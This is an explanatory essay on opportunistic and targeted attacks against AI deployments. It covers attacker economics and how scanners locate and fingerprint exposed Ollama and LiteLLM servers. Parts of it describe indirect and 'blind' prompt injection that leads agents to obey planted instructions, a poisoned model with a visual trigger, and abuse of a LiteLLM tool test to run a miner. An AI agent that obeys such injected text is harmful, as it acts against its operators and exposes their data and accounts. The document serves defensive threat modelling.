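# Opportunistic Scanning and Targeted Attacks on AI Systems: Threat Models and Defences

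## What separates an opportunistic attack from a targeted one

An opportunistic attacker searches the internet for any machine with a weakness they know how to exploit, and attacks whatever they find. A targeted attacker chooses one organisation first and then looks for a way in. This distinction is older than AI systems but applies to them too, because many companies now run AI software on exposed servers, which anyone on the internet can reach, and what those servers hold is valuable to both kinds of attacker. An organisation writing a threat model (an account of what it protects, who might attack it, how they could get in and what it does about each route) has to know which kind of attacker it is planning for.

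### The parts of an AI deployment

A company might offer its customers a support assistant and run most of it on its own machines. When a customer types a question into a web page, the web application behind it, an ordinary program with logins and a customer database, looks up relevant passages in a document store and sends them with the question to an AI gateway. The gateway is a proxy, such as LiteLLM, that passes requests on to models, often from several outside providers, and holds the keys those providers use for billing. If the company also runs its own model, the gateway forwards some requests to an inference server, software such as Ollama or vLLM that loads the model's weights (large files of numbers produced by training) and computes an answer. If the assistant is an agent, the model can also use tools to query a database, open a support ticket or run a command.

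*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) stresses that the model is only one component of a larger system. An intruder who already has some access to the machines, it adds, will often find it easier to attack the AI component by ordinary hacking than by the mathematical methods common in the academic literature.

Attackers want different things from different parts of an AI system. A thief may want to copy the weights if the company trained them at its own expense. If the company downloaded them from a public site, copying them gains nothing, but altering them still might, because that changes the model's answers. Attackers can also plant malicious weights at the source a company downloads from. Smith and Ingram describe the discovery in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose files could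 run an attacker's code when loaded.

An inference server offers attackers free computing power, and its memory holds secrets. In May 2026 the security firm Cyera disclosed a flaw that let an outsider read an Ollama server's memory without logging in. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) lists API keys, other users' conversations and system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) among the data that could leak.

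The gateway is probably the most valuable single machine to an attacker. A LiteLLM proxy can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini at once, and may also have permissions in the cloud account of the company running it, according to *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz on attacks it recorded. Attackers use stolen keys for LLMjacking, which means using or reselling model access that somebody else pays for.

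The document store contains whatever the company thought the model should see, such as contracts or customer files. An intruder may want to read these documents or add one, since text in the store ends up in the model's input. An attacker who can steer the agent may not need their own password to reach the databases and code repositories its tools connect to. The web application still leads to stored records, the oldest of these targets. In the 2012 breaches that Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2013) analysed, most of the stolen records came from web application and database servers.

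### How the attacker picks the victim

Verizon's analysts classified hundreds of real breaches by how the attacker chose the victim. They called an attack opportunistic if the attacker chose the victim because it had a weakness they knew how to exploit, and targeted if the attacker chose the victim first and then worked out what weaknesses it had. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes nearly the same distinction. It describes a targeted attacker as one who has a specific interest in the organisation or has been paid to attack it, and who may spend months preparing.

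In an opportunistic attack, the attacker chooses a victim because of a weakness found there, not because of who the victim is. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the victim in advance and puts in effort specific to that victim. The requirement of specific effort goes slightly beyond Verizon's wording, and the hard cases below depend on it.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. NCSC counts software flaws, misused features and user errors as vulnerabilities. A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, such as CVE-2026-7482 for the Ollama memory flaw. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. Fingerprinting means sending harmless requests to a server to learn which software, version or model it runs.

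A honeypot is a decoy server with no legitimate users, which researchers run to record who contacts it and what they try. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses over 84 days, using decoys that imitated Ollama. Most of the interactions were automated discovery and fingerprinting. Because such a decoy doesn't belong to an organisation that anyone would single out, the attackers it records are almost bound to be opportunistic. Researchers can therefore learn very little from honeypot counts about how common targeted attacks are.

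In its 2012 data, Verizon classed about 75% of 487 breaches as opportunistic and 25% as targeted. This ratio depends on the mix of cases. A year earlier, half of the attacks on larger organisations had been targeted, but in 2012 the share was about a quarter for large and small organisations alike. Verizon attributed this to a batch of espionage cases that hit organisations of every size. These figures predate today's AI deployments by a decade, so they are not a reliable estimate of the share of attacks on AI systems that are targeted.

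### Skill, damage and automation

Verizon rated an attack's difficulty separately from whether it was targeted, although people often use "targeted" to mean "skilled". Its four-step scale ran from "very low" (an average user could have done it) to "high" (advanced skills, much customisation or extensive resources). It rated the attacker's initial access as "moderate" in 22% of breaches, most of them espionage cases, and as "high" in fewer than 1%. Even a "moderate" rating implies skilled techniques or some customisation. Skill and targeting therefore went together to some degree, but about a quarter of breaches were targeted, so even targeted attackers seldom needed advanced skills to get in. According to Verizon, the rating reflects the defender's readiness more than the attacker's talent, because attackers don't use difficult techniques where easy ones will work. "High" ratings were more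 common for what the attacker did once inside, at one breach in five.

NCSC likewise separates commodity tools, which anyone can download, from bespoke ones, and observes that attackers of every level tend to try the commodity tools first. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) instead pair breadth with "script kiddies" who reuse old exploits, and depth with well-resourced groups that develop zero-days. That is a fair description of what was usual, but it fails as a definition because some of the attackers Wiz recorded on its decoys knew LiteLLM's internals well enough to extract its master key from the running program's memory.

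The damage an attack does is also an unreliable sign of whether it was targeted. NCSC calls targeted attacks "often more damaging" because the attacker has fitted them to the victim, but untargeted attacks can do great damage too. The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 copied itself from machine to machine at random, and nobody had singled out hospitals as targets. It infected 300,000 devices in 150 countries and affected the NHS, Britain's public health service, according to NCSC's *The cyber threat to UK business*.

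The third confusion is between automated and opportunistic attacks, although targeted attacks can be automated too. An article in the trade publication SecurityWeek on a Verizon breach report, for instance, names "automated and targeted approaches" as the two strategies that defenders must handle, but NCSC describes targeted attackers pointing standard network scanners at the organisation they have chosen. Automated attacks can also now be tailored to each victim. Carlini and colleagues describe malware that would use a language model to read the messages and look at the photographs on each infected computer, searching for material to blackmail its owner. The malware would do all of this without the attacker knowing beforehand who the victims would be.

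### The other meaning of "targeted"

In machine-learning research, "targeted" has a different meaning: it describes the error an attacker wants to cause, regardless of who owns the classifier. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known demonstration in which carefully computed noise added to a photograph of a school bus makes an image classifier label it "ostrich", although the photograph looks unchanged to a person. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls such an attack targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier gives, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

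An older taxonomy, from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), falls between the two usages. It sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first is influence, meaning whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the finished system. The second is the kind of harm, which may be letting hostile input through or making the system unusable. The third is specificity, which runs from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one input or a small set, to indiscriminate ones, where any input from a broad class will do. The group's later paper, *The security of machine learning* (2010), notes that each axis, especially specificity, is "a spectrum of choices".

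*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes two attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the mail it receives. In the indiscriminate attack, the attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary. Once the filter has trained on them, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail of all kinds. In the targeted attack, the attacker knows roughly what one expected email will contain and sends messages full of its likely words, so that the filter blocks that email. In a test on an inbox of 5,000 emails, with an attacker who guessed each word of the expected email correctly half the time, the targeted attack was highly effective even when attack messages made up a small share of the training mail.

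Suppose a merchant uses the dictionary version to wreck a competitor's inbox. The attack is indiscriminate in Barreno and colleagues' sense, since any blocked email will do, but targeted in the security sense, since the merchant chose the competitor. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) clears up part of this confusion by separating attack specificity from error specificity. Attack specificity is whether the attacker is after a given user or service or any of them, and error specificity is whether the attacker needs one particular wrong output. Biggio and Roli warn in a footnote that using "targeted" for error specificity invites confusion with attack specificity.

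An attack can aim for a specific error, a specific victim, both, or neither. Smith and Ingram describe a poisoned model that classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign has a yellow square on it. An attacker who uploads such a model to a public site has chosen the exact error, but the victim is whoever downloads the model. From here on, "targeted" refers to the choice of victim.

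### Three hard cases

A mass campaign against one product can still be opportunistic, as attacks on LiteLLM show. Attackers exploited a critical vulnerability in it within five days of its public disclosure, according to Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, which draws on a security company's network of AI honeypots. Wiz observed attackers abusing a LiteLLM function for testing tool connections. They submitted a fake tool that started a cryptocurrency miner and then returned a valid reply, so the test appeared to succeed. These attackers chose LiteLLM in advance and put effort into understanding it, but their victims were whichever organisations had left it reachable and unpatched. The campaign is opportunistic because the same tooling works against all of them. This distinction is less clear when a product has few users, since an attacker who studies software that only five hospitals run has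 come close to choosing those hospitals as targets.

A scan's best finds may also go to a human intruder. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* shows what such a scan can collect. Between late February and early June 2026, its decoys received roughly 60,000 requests that mainly checked whether a server was alive or which version it ran, and about 31,000 that read the list of available models. None carried an exploit. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* covers 91,403 sessions on Ollama decoys and describes two campaigns that its analysts interpret as systematic mapping of AI deployments, though one also exploited flaws that force a server to connect to a machine the attacker controls. Suppose somebody sorts the results of such a scan, notices that one address belongs to a bank, and sells the address. The sale is plausible, since NCSC mentions intruders who leave a way in for others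 to whom they have sold access. However, Zenity Labs counted only reconnaissance requests and inferred that an informed attack would follow. The attack is opportunistic up to the sale. Afterwards the buyer puts effort into studying this particular bank, but noticed it only because its server was open.

The last case depends on prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that an attacker can do this without interacting with the model directly, by putting the text somewhere an agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a database record. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, notes that an attacker who poisons a shared page once can affect many agents with no further work. Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2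 billion web addresses for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) and confirmed 15,300 embedded instructions on 11,700 pages. Most of the instructions came from a few recurring templates. Many were not break-in attempts; some site owners were trying to protect their content or detect AI crawlers.

Verizon's wording fits malicious pages poorly, because victims come to the page without the attacker first finding a weakness in them. The attack is still opportunistic, since the attacker's plan doesn't depend on who the victims are. Wiz saw a more active form, which it calls blind prompt injection, in which attackers sent instructions to any agent they could reach and waited for a signal that one had obeyed. An attacker can also narrow the audience of a page by choosing where to put the text. Instructions hidden in a general news site will reach anyone's agent, but an attacker can aim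 at one company by hiding them in the documentation of a library its programmers use.

### A scale with a middle

The choice of victim is a spectrum, as Barreno and colleagues observed of their own axis. An attack's place on it depends on when the attacker chose the victim and how much of the work would be useless against anyone else. An attack is plainly targeted if the attacker chose the victim before knowing of any weakness and most of the work fits that victim alone. It is plainly opportunistic if neither is true. Attacks that meet only one condition fall in between. For example, the attacker picked the bank on the scanner's list late but considered it worth individual attention. Another attacker might choose a company early and flood its website with traffic from a rented botnet, a network of hijacked machines, but could turn the same flood on anyone. NCSC counts the flood as a targeted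 attack, which fits the choice of victim but hardly fits the effort.

A defender can best tell the two apart by asking what the attacker would have done if the weakness had been missing. The people behind the LiteLLM campaign would have moved on to the next server without noticing. The buyer of the bank's address might have tried a few other ways into the bank before returning to the list. An intruder paid by a rival to get this bank's documents would have kept looking for another way in.

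## Why attackers choose many victims or one

Most attackers want money, so an attack has to bring in more than it costs. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, built an economic model on that condition to explain why only a small fraction of internet users seemed to come to harm each year. Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet, many of them without basic precautions. The model predates today's AI deployments, and most of its examples concern spam and bank passwords, but it still explains why one attacker scans thousands of servers while another spends months on a single company.

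### How costs grow with the number of victims

Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition for a sustainable attack as

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. The average covers every attack, including those that fail. The cost covers the break-in, the search for a victim and the work of turning access into money.

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divides attacks by how their cost changes as the number of victims grows. Let C(N) be the cost of attacking N people. In a scalable attack, such as spam, C(2N) is far less than 2 × C(N). Once a spammer has the infrastructure, sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million, as *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), Threatpost's account of Herley's talk, explains. In a non-scalable attack, the cost grows in proportion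 to the number of victims, so C(2N) = 2 × C(N). An attack is non-scalable if a person has to do new work for each victim, such as reading up on an employee before writing them a convincing email.

The reward in both cases is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the share of attacks that succeed (the yield), and V is the average value of a success. Herley compares the two kinds of attacker using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned 2,800 dollars. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost 2,800 dollars. For the same money, an attacker who spent one hour of minimum-wage labour on each victim could reach 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many, so the targeted attacker has to make up the difference through yield and value.

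A higher success rate does not by itself make it worthwhile to target individuals. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, but even that 4.5-fold increase would not have justified the cost of personalising for the spammer. The campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, and Herley calculates that personalising would have paid only if it added less than two thousandths of a cent to the cost of each one. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) suggests that AI may have overturned this conclusion, and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) likewise expects cheaper tailoring to put more targets under attack.

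A targeted attacker therefore needs victims worth far more than average. If the mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, the targeted attacker can match the income with victims worth 1,000 times as much and a yield ten times as high. This is possible only if a few victims hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough, since fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, according to the abstract of *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Value is probably at least as concentrated among AI deployments, because few companies have trained weights worth stealing and a great many run copies of a free model.

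Mass attackers have a different problem, which is competition with each other. When many people automate the same attack, they all sell the same stolen goods and the price drops. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of Herley's later paper, cites a market where hijacked machines sold for 100 to 180 dollars per thousand, or less than 20 cents each.

Scalable attacks are usually opportunistic and targeted attacks are usually non-scalable, but the terms aren't interchangeable. The Nigerian advance-fee scam, for example, is opportunistic throughout, because it starts with a mass email to anybody and continues with whoever replies. It stops being scalable at the first reply, because the scammer then has to correspond with each person for hours.

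Mass attackers also favour popular software because of what an attack costs to develop. Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. A mass attacker therefore has more reason to study Ollama than a gateway that one company wrote for itself.

There is some evidence that mass attackers economise in this way. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that attackers won't develop a new exploit while an old one still works. It predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one vulnerability per software version, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec supported these predictions. Earlier research cited in the paper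 found that attackers on the web used about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities then in public databases. However, the Symantec data are old, and attackers have not been slow to exploit AI software, as the quick attacks on LiteLLM showed. Their preference for easy and widespread weaknesses may well have lasted longer.

### Finding a victim worth attacking

An attacker who can't afford to attack everyone has to choose, and profitable victims are hard to recognise from outside. A victim is profitable only if they have money and the attacker can get in and get the money out. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) calculates that if each success brings a net gain G and each failure loses C, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of profitable victims is above C / (G + C). If 1% of the population is profitable, the net gain from a success must be more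 than 99 times the loss from a failure.

Otherwise the attacker relies on visible signs, such as a company's size, its industry or the software it uses. Call the share of the population that is profitable d. Let tp, the true-positive rate, be the share of profitable victims whom the signs pick out, and fp, the false-positive rate, the share of unprofitable ones whom they pick out by mistake. In a population of N, the attacker makes d × tp × N attacks that pay and (1 − d) × fp × N that don't. If at least a share T of all attacks must pay for the attacker to stay in business, then

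d × tp / (d × tp + (1 − d) × fp) ≥ T

which rearranges to

tp / fp ≥ [T / (1 − T)] × [(1 − d) / d]

When T and d are both small, the right-hand side is close to T/d.

In Herley's example, one victim in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay. T/d is then 500 (the exact formula gives 526), so the signs must be about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among the rest. In a population of a million companies, 100 would be profitable. Suppose the signs pick out 80 of these. The attacker can have at most 19 failures for each success, or 1,520 in all, so the signs can pick out no more than about one in 660 of the other 999,900 companies. For comparison, the figures Herley cites for mammograms give a ratio of true-positive to false-positive rate of about 14.5, even though doctors have refined the test over decades with data on huge numbers of patients.

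The rarer profitable victims are, the less likely it is that a company that looks like one is profitable to attack. Suppose that when one company in 100 is profitable to attack, a company showing certain signs has a 90% chance of being profitable. If only one in 100,000 is profitable, the same signs give a chance of about 0.9%. (Herley's paper gives a figure ten times lower because it uses an approximation that fails when the probability is high.) Better signs are also hard to find, because an attacker needs many examples of profitable victims to learn what they look like, and won't find many without good signs.

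Attackers have to choose victims carefully even when the prize is huge. If each attempt costs $20 and about one in 1,000 succeeds, yielding $20,000, an attacker who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. Herley concludes that attackers with limited budgets will stick to the most likely victims and leave most of the profitable ones alone. In one of the paper's calculations, 2,000 people in a population of 200 million would each repay an attack 100 times over. Even if the attacker can rank a profitable person above an unprofitable one 90% of the time, the most profitable strategy reaches only 80 of the 2,000.

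Attackers can improve these odds with a first stage that takes little effort and sorts the victims. Herley argues that this is why Nigerian scammers tell a ridiculous story about millions. The story puts off nearly everybody, and the few who answer are the people most likely to pay, so the scammer spends hours of correspondence only on good prospects. Fingerprinting sorts servers in a similar way. A vulnerable version shows that the attacker can probably get in, and is far better evidence than a company's size or industry, but it doesn't show how much the contents are worth.

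In CircleID's *The Importance of Understanding Attacker Target Selection* (2021), Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin gives examples of how attackers use information about their victims. Criminals who break into a cyber insurer can get a list of its clients and set each ransom at the limit of the client's policy. The DarkSide ransomware group studied its victims' finances and attacked one company during a week when it was moving its files to the cloud and had no clean backups.

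Bellovin's other examples are attacks on suppliers. Intruders who broke into the software companies SolarWinds and Kaseya could then reach thousands of customers. Breaking into a supplier takes effort specific to that company, but the reward grows with the number of its customers. Hetzel and colleagues measure this effect by counting the people affected by each stolen secret. If everyone relies on one central authority to vouch for encryption keys, one stolen secret exposes everyone. In 2009 data from a decentralised network whose members vouch for each other, stealing the best-connected key would have directly exposed 965 members of a group of 39,796. A company that runs an AI gateway for many customers is like the central authority, and should count what its customers hold when it estimates how attractive a target it is.

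### A scan and an intrusion compared

The prices in this example are invented. An attacker spends 2,000 dollars preparing a scan and an exploit for exposed inference servers, plus 10 cents for each server attacked. The scan finds 5,000 servers. Some yield nothing and a few yield a lot, but the average is 3 dollars each, mostly from reselling access to the models. The attacker earns 15,000 dollars, spends 2,500 and keeps 12,500. With 10,000 servers, the income doubles to 30,000 dollars while the cost rises only to 3,000.

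This attacker earns 3 dollars a server, too little to pay for a close look at each one. Paying someone 20 dollars to spend an hour on each of the 5,000 servers would cost 100,000 dollars, several times what the whole scan earns. A valuable contract in one company's document store might therefore go unread.

A second attacker wants one company's weights and expects the intrusion to cost 20,000 dollars, with a 10% chance of success. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives the expected payoff of a single attack as p × V − C, where p is the chance of success, V the value of the prize and C the attacker's cost. The expected payoff here is 0.1 × V − 20,000, which is positive only if the weights are worth more than 200,000 dollars to the attacker. If they are worth 300,000 dollars, the expected profit is 10,000 dollars, which is less than the profit from the scan and much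 less certain. An attacker with 100,000 dollars can pay for five such attempts on different companies and has a 59% chance of failing at all five.

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker knows the prize is there. If only one in five promising companies has weights worth taking, and the attacker can't tell which until after breaking in, the break-even prize rises to a million dollars.

A defender can raise the threshold too. Halving the intruder's chance of success to 5%, or doubling the cost of the attempt, would raise the original threshold from 200,000 to 400,000 dollars. The scan is harder to discourage, because a company that takes its server off the open internet protects itself but costs the scanner only 3 dollars, too little to affect the campaign.

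The formula assumes that the attacker's gain equals the victim's loss, which *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* acknowledges is a simplification. Leaked patient records, for example, may sell for little on the black market and still ruin a clinic. A company therefore needs to estimate both what attackers stand to gain, since they base their decisions on it, and what it stands to lose, since it has to plan for that loss.

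### What most organisations can neglect

Herley argues that most internet users could never have a persistent attacker of their own. Even if there were two million attackers, the two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one. Security textbooks often assume that a single defender faces a single attacker who will try every possible attack until one works, so the defender has to block all of them, and blocking most is no better than blocking none. Herley objects that this assumption can't hold across the whole internet.

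*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. A person's weakest point therefore matters a great deal to an attacker who has singled them out, but is of little use to a mass attacker unless many other people share the weakness and a program can find it.

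Nobody can neglect scalable attacks, because they reach everyone. People may be able to neglect non-scalable attacks that would be profitable against very few victims, whose profitable victims look like everybody else, or that are hard to turn into money. Herley's example is spying on a screen or keyboard from close by. If this would pay against one device in 100,000, an attacker who needs one attack in 20 to be profitable must find signs that are 5,000 times more common among profitable devices than among devices overall.

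A company whose support assistant runs on weights that anyone can download can safely ignore the risk that a thief will bribe an employee to copy them. It still needs to secure its server, because the computing power and API keys are valuable to any attacker who finds them.

Such judgements depend on knowing what attackers value, and Bellovin argues that defenders have been getting this wrong for almost 30 years. In the early 1990s, attackers planted password-collecting programs on internet providers' main network links because far more passwords passed through these than through an ordinary site. Later they went after payment processors, which most people didn't know existed. Herley accepts that some judgements will have to be made in retrospect, and would add defences wherever attackers are visibly making money from a type of victim or attack.

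The attacks that are hard to profit from have also changed. Herley thought bank passwords were the most valuable thing to steal from an ordinary user, but still hard to turn into money, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers and thieves struggle to recruit people to move the money. His paper treated ransomware as just another possible strategy. By 2025, ransomware was popular, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to its high profit per victim and the ready supply of tools for collecting ransoms. An organisation that relied on Herley's list of unprofitable attacks would have been unprepared for this change, even though the reasoning behind the list was sound.

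### Attackers who do not need a profit

Herley's model covers only attackers who want money, so it does not show which victims are most at risk from other attackers. Carlini and colleagues mention several other motives. Curiosity led to the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet. In 1996, hackers changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice" to make a political point. Some attackers want to disrupt a service, and states break into systems to gather intelligence or disable an adversary's infrastructure.

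For many of these attackers, getting in is the whole aim, so the difficulty of turning access into money doesn't protect the victim. Finding a victim may not be an obstacle either, since an intelligence agency that wants a particular ministry's documents already knows where to look. States still have limited staff and budgets, and presumably prefer cheap attacks to expensive ones. The formula could still apply if secrets, revenge or amusement count as gains, and Allodi and colleagues allow for attackers whose reward is admiration on hacker forums. But a defender who can't put a figure on those gains can't work out which attacks are too expensive for an attacker to bother with.

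Even attackers who want money sometimes attack at a loss because they misjudge their prospects. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker overestimates the return by a factor of almost 7,000 because they are too optimistic about the number of profitable victims, the gain from each and their own ability to spot them. Such attackers may soon give up, but they can do damage first.

The textbook rule that a defender must guard every route applies again when the asset is valuable enough. In Herley's formula this happens when the attacker's gain is infinite or the cost is zero, but a large finite gain can have nearly the same effect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state would pay a billion dollars for an AI company's unreleased weights. A 20,000-dollar attempt is then worth making if its chance of success is better than one in 50,000. The company therefore can't dismiss routes that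 sound far-fetched, such as bribing a cleaner or tampering with a supplier's equipment. The firm with the downloaded support assistant can dismiss both, unless a state would like to read the conversations of one of its customers.

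## How scanners find exposed AI servers

A mass attacker needs victims that a program can find with little effort, and exposed AI servers are unusually easy to find this way. The attacker needs no exploit or stolen password to collect addresses, identify the software running at each, read the list of models there, send a trivial prompt to see whether a model responds, save the result and check again later.

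### From an address to a list of targets

Scanners can collect addresses by sweeping the internet directly. Server programs wait for connections on numbered ports, and each product has a default number, such as 11434 for Ollama and 4000 for LiteLLM. IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for one well-connected machine to try a single port on all of them within an hour. IPv6 has far too many to try one by one, so scanners have to guess which ranges are in use.

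The other way is to query an index such as Shodan, Censys or FOFA, search engines that continuously sweep the internet and record what answered at each address. A query takes seconds and sends no traffic to the servers it finds. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a paper about a honeypot that imitates AI services, reports that these scanners index new AI servers within hours.

Some evidence suggests that attackers rely on these indexes. In OllamaDrama, the 84-day study of Ollama decoys, only 1,072 of the 2,793 visiting addresses requested the server's front page, where a scanner would normally start. The attackers using the other addresses may have already learned from an index that Ollama was there. Elzer and colleagues note that some attackers may instead have used different addresses for different steps, or gone straight to the functions they wanted.

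An open port is weak evidence of an AI server, because unrelated software can use the same port number. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a survey of routers and similar devices, counted a service as an AI server only if it gave a reply typical of AI server software and also showed evidence of a model. It confirmed only one Ollama server this way. This is unsurprising, since few people run a language model on a router.

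Typical replies are easy to collect. For example, Ollama's front page contains only the words "Ollama is running". In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) compiled such signs for 15 products, including default ports, page titles, response headers and browser icons. They used them to write FOFA queries, which they refined until a manual check of samples found only 2.8% false positives. Attackers can build and run such queries on FOFA too.

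The scanner next requests a list of the server's models. On Ollama, the reply gives each model's name, size, format and date of last change. A separate request returns the software version, but only the model list shows whether the server is worth using. Zenity Labs describes a large, capable or uncensored model as a prize in itself.

A model on the list may not answer. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the scanning company sent two short questions to every model on about 10,600 Ollama servers, and only about 1,500 servers answered at least one. Attackers therefore also test whether models respond, usually with a harmless prompt. The most frequent prompts in GreyNoise's records were "hi" and a question about the number of US states. In OllamaDrama, about 60% of the requests to Ollama's main text-generation function were simple sums.

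Some scanners use more careful tests. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a riddle about runaway sheep whose numbers changed each time, so that a decoy with stored answers would get it wrong. Other visitors asked the model for its real name and told it not to repeat the label in the request. A server's operator can give a cheap model the name of an expensive one, so anyone who plans to resell access has a reason to check.

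Lists of working servers go out of date quickly. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of Ollama servers over 293 days of scanning, found that 36% of the servers appeared only once. This gives scanners a reason to return. In OllamaDrama, repeated requests from the same address were typically a few minutes apart. Most visitors finished within about a week, but a few kept probing for nearly the whole 84 days.

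### Why AI servers are easy to recognise and often open

AI servers give the programs that use them information they need, such as a list of the models a chat application can offer. Many products also accept requests in the format that OpenAI made standard, so one script can query Ollama, LiteLLM and others with little adjustment. Requiring a login would stop most of these queries, but many products don't require one.

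A fresh installation of Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, citing Ollama's own documentation. This contradicts Hou and colleagues, who write that Ollama exposes its interface publicly by default. But the interface has no login, and changing one setting makes it reachable from anywhere. People change that setting for ordinary reasons, such as using the model from a second computer.

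Other products are exposed for different reasons. According to Zenity Labs, LiteLLM accepts connections from any network by default and leaves authentication to the operator, and some operators choose keys that are easy to guess. LangServe, a tool for publishing AI applications, has no login by default, but it accepts outside connections only if the operator enables them. The agent platform OpenClaw blocks outside connections and requires authentication by default, but people still expose it by overriding these settings.

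Hammouchi and Lenzini see a common pattern in these cases, in which developers of AI software assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. They cite Ray, a system for running AI workloads on many machines, whose documentation states that its control panel has no login because a firewall should protect it. Operators who don't read this or misjudge where their network ends expose the panel.

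Ollama's maintainers have for years defended leaving logins to other software. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), an angry post from a service that searches for exposed systems, traces the dispute to October 2023, when users first asked for a login. A contributor later submitted working code for one. Ollama's founder declined it in September 2024 and recommended putting a proxy in front of the server, because organisations need different login systems and existing proxies already support them.

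The 12,269 open servers LeakIX found show that thousands of people didn't follow this advice. In reply to the advice, LeakIX cites them as proof that nobody follows it, but its count wouldn't include a server behind a well-configured proxy. LeakIX's comparison with MongoDB is a stronger argument. That database also once shipped without a login, and in January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. MongoDB's developers eventually changed the defaults.

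### How many servers are exposed

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from fewer than 8,000 to more than 300,000. Cornelißen reports the lowest recent figure, 7,675, from a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) reports the highest, an estimate by Cyera, the firm that disclosed the Ollama memory flaw.

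Much of the difference between counts comes from how long each one ran. SentinelLABS found 175,108 different Ollama servers over 293 days, but only about 23,000 formed a persistent core. Another long survey, which Elzer and colleagues cite, found 152,137 over 362 days, while Shodan listed nearly 20,000 at one time. Long counts include servers that appeared only briefly, and they can count one machine several times if its address changes, as addresses on home connections often do.

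Decoys also inflate the totals, and may have made up about half of the apparent Ollama servers that Censys found. Its first count was 21,100 hosts, more than half of them in one Amazon network where over 70% of the hosts ran 49 or more different services. No host at the German provider Hetzner ran more than 26. A real server rarely offers dozens of unrelated services, so Censys removed every host with more than 45, which left the 10,600 it later queried.

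Hou and colleagues' count of 155,423 Ollama services in April 2025 may also include decoys. Only about 32,000 of these services used Ollama's default port, and more than a quarter of the services they found across all products were on Amazon's networks. They manually checked whether the software was what it appeared to be, but a good decoy would pass that check.

Scans also differ in which ports they cover. Censys tries all 65,535 ports on each address. More than a quarter of the Ollama servers it found were not on the default port, 11434, so a scan of that port alone would miss them.

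Counts of exposed servers can rise because a search index has become better at recognising them. Cisco's Talos researchers found 1,139 exposed Ollama servers through Shodan in September 2025, and insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found over 25,000 with the same query in April 2026. Censys's figures suggest that Shodan's improved recognition of Ollama explains nearly all of this 22-fold increase, although the post, which acknowledges the improvement, argues that it can't. Censys found 21,100 hosts, including decoys, in September 2025, so the real growth by April may have been less than a fifth.

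The snapshots since then don't show a clear rise in Ollama servers. They suggest that between 8,000 and 25,000 are reachable at any one time, and the upper end probably includes many decoys. Any growth may be in other products. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports an increase of more than 60% over nine months for exposed AI tools in general.

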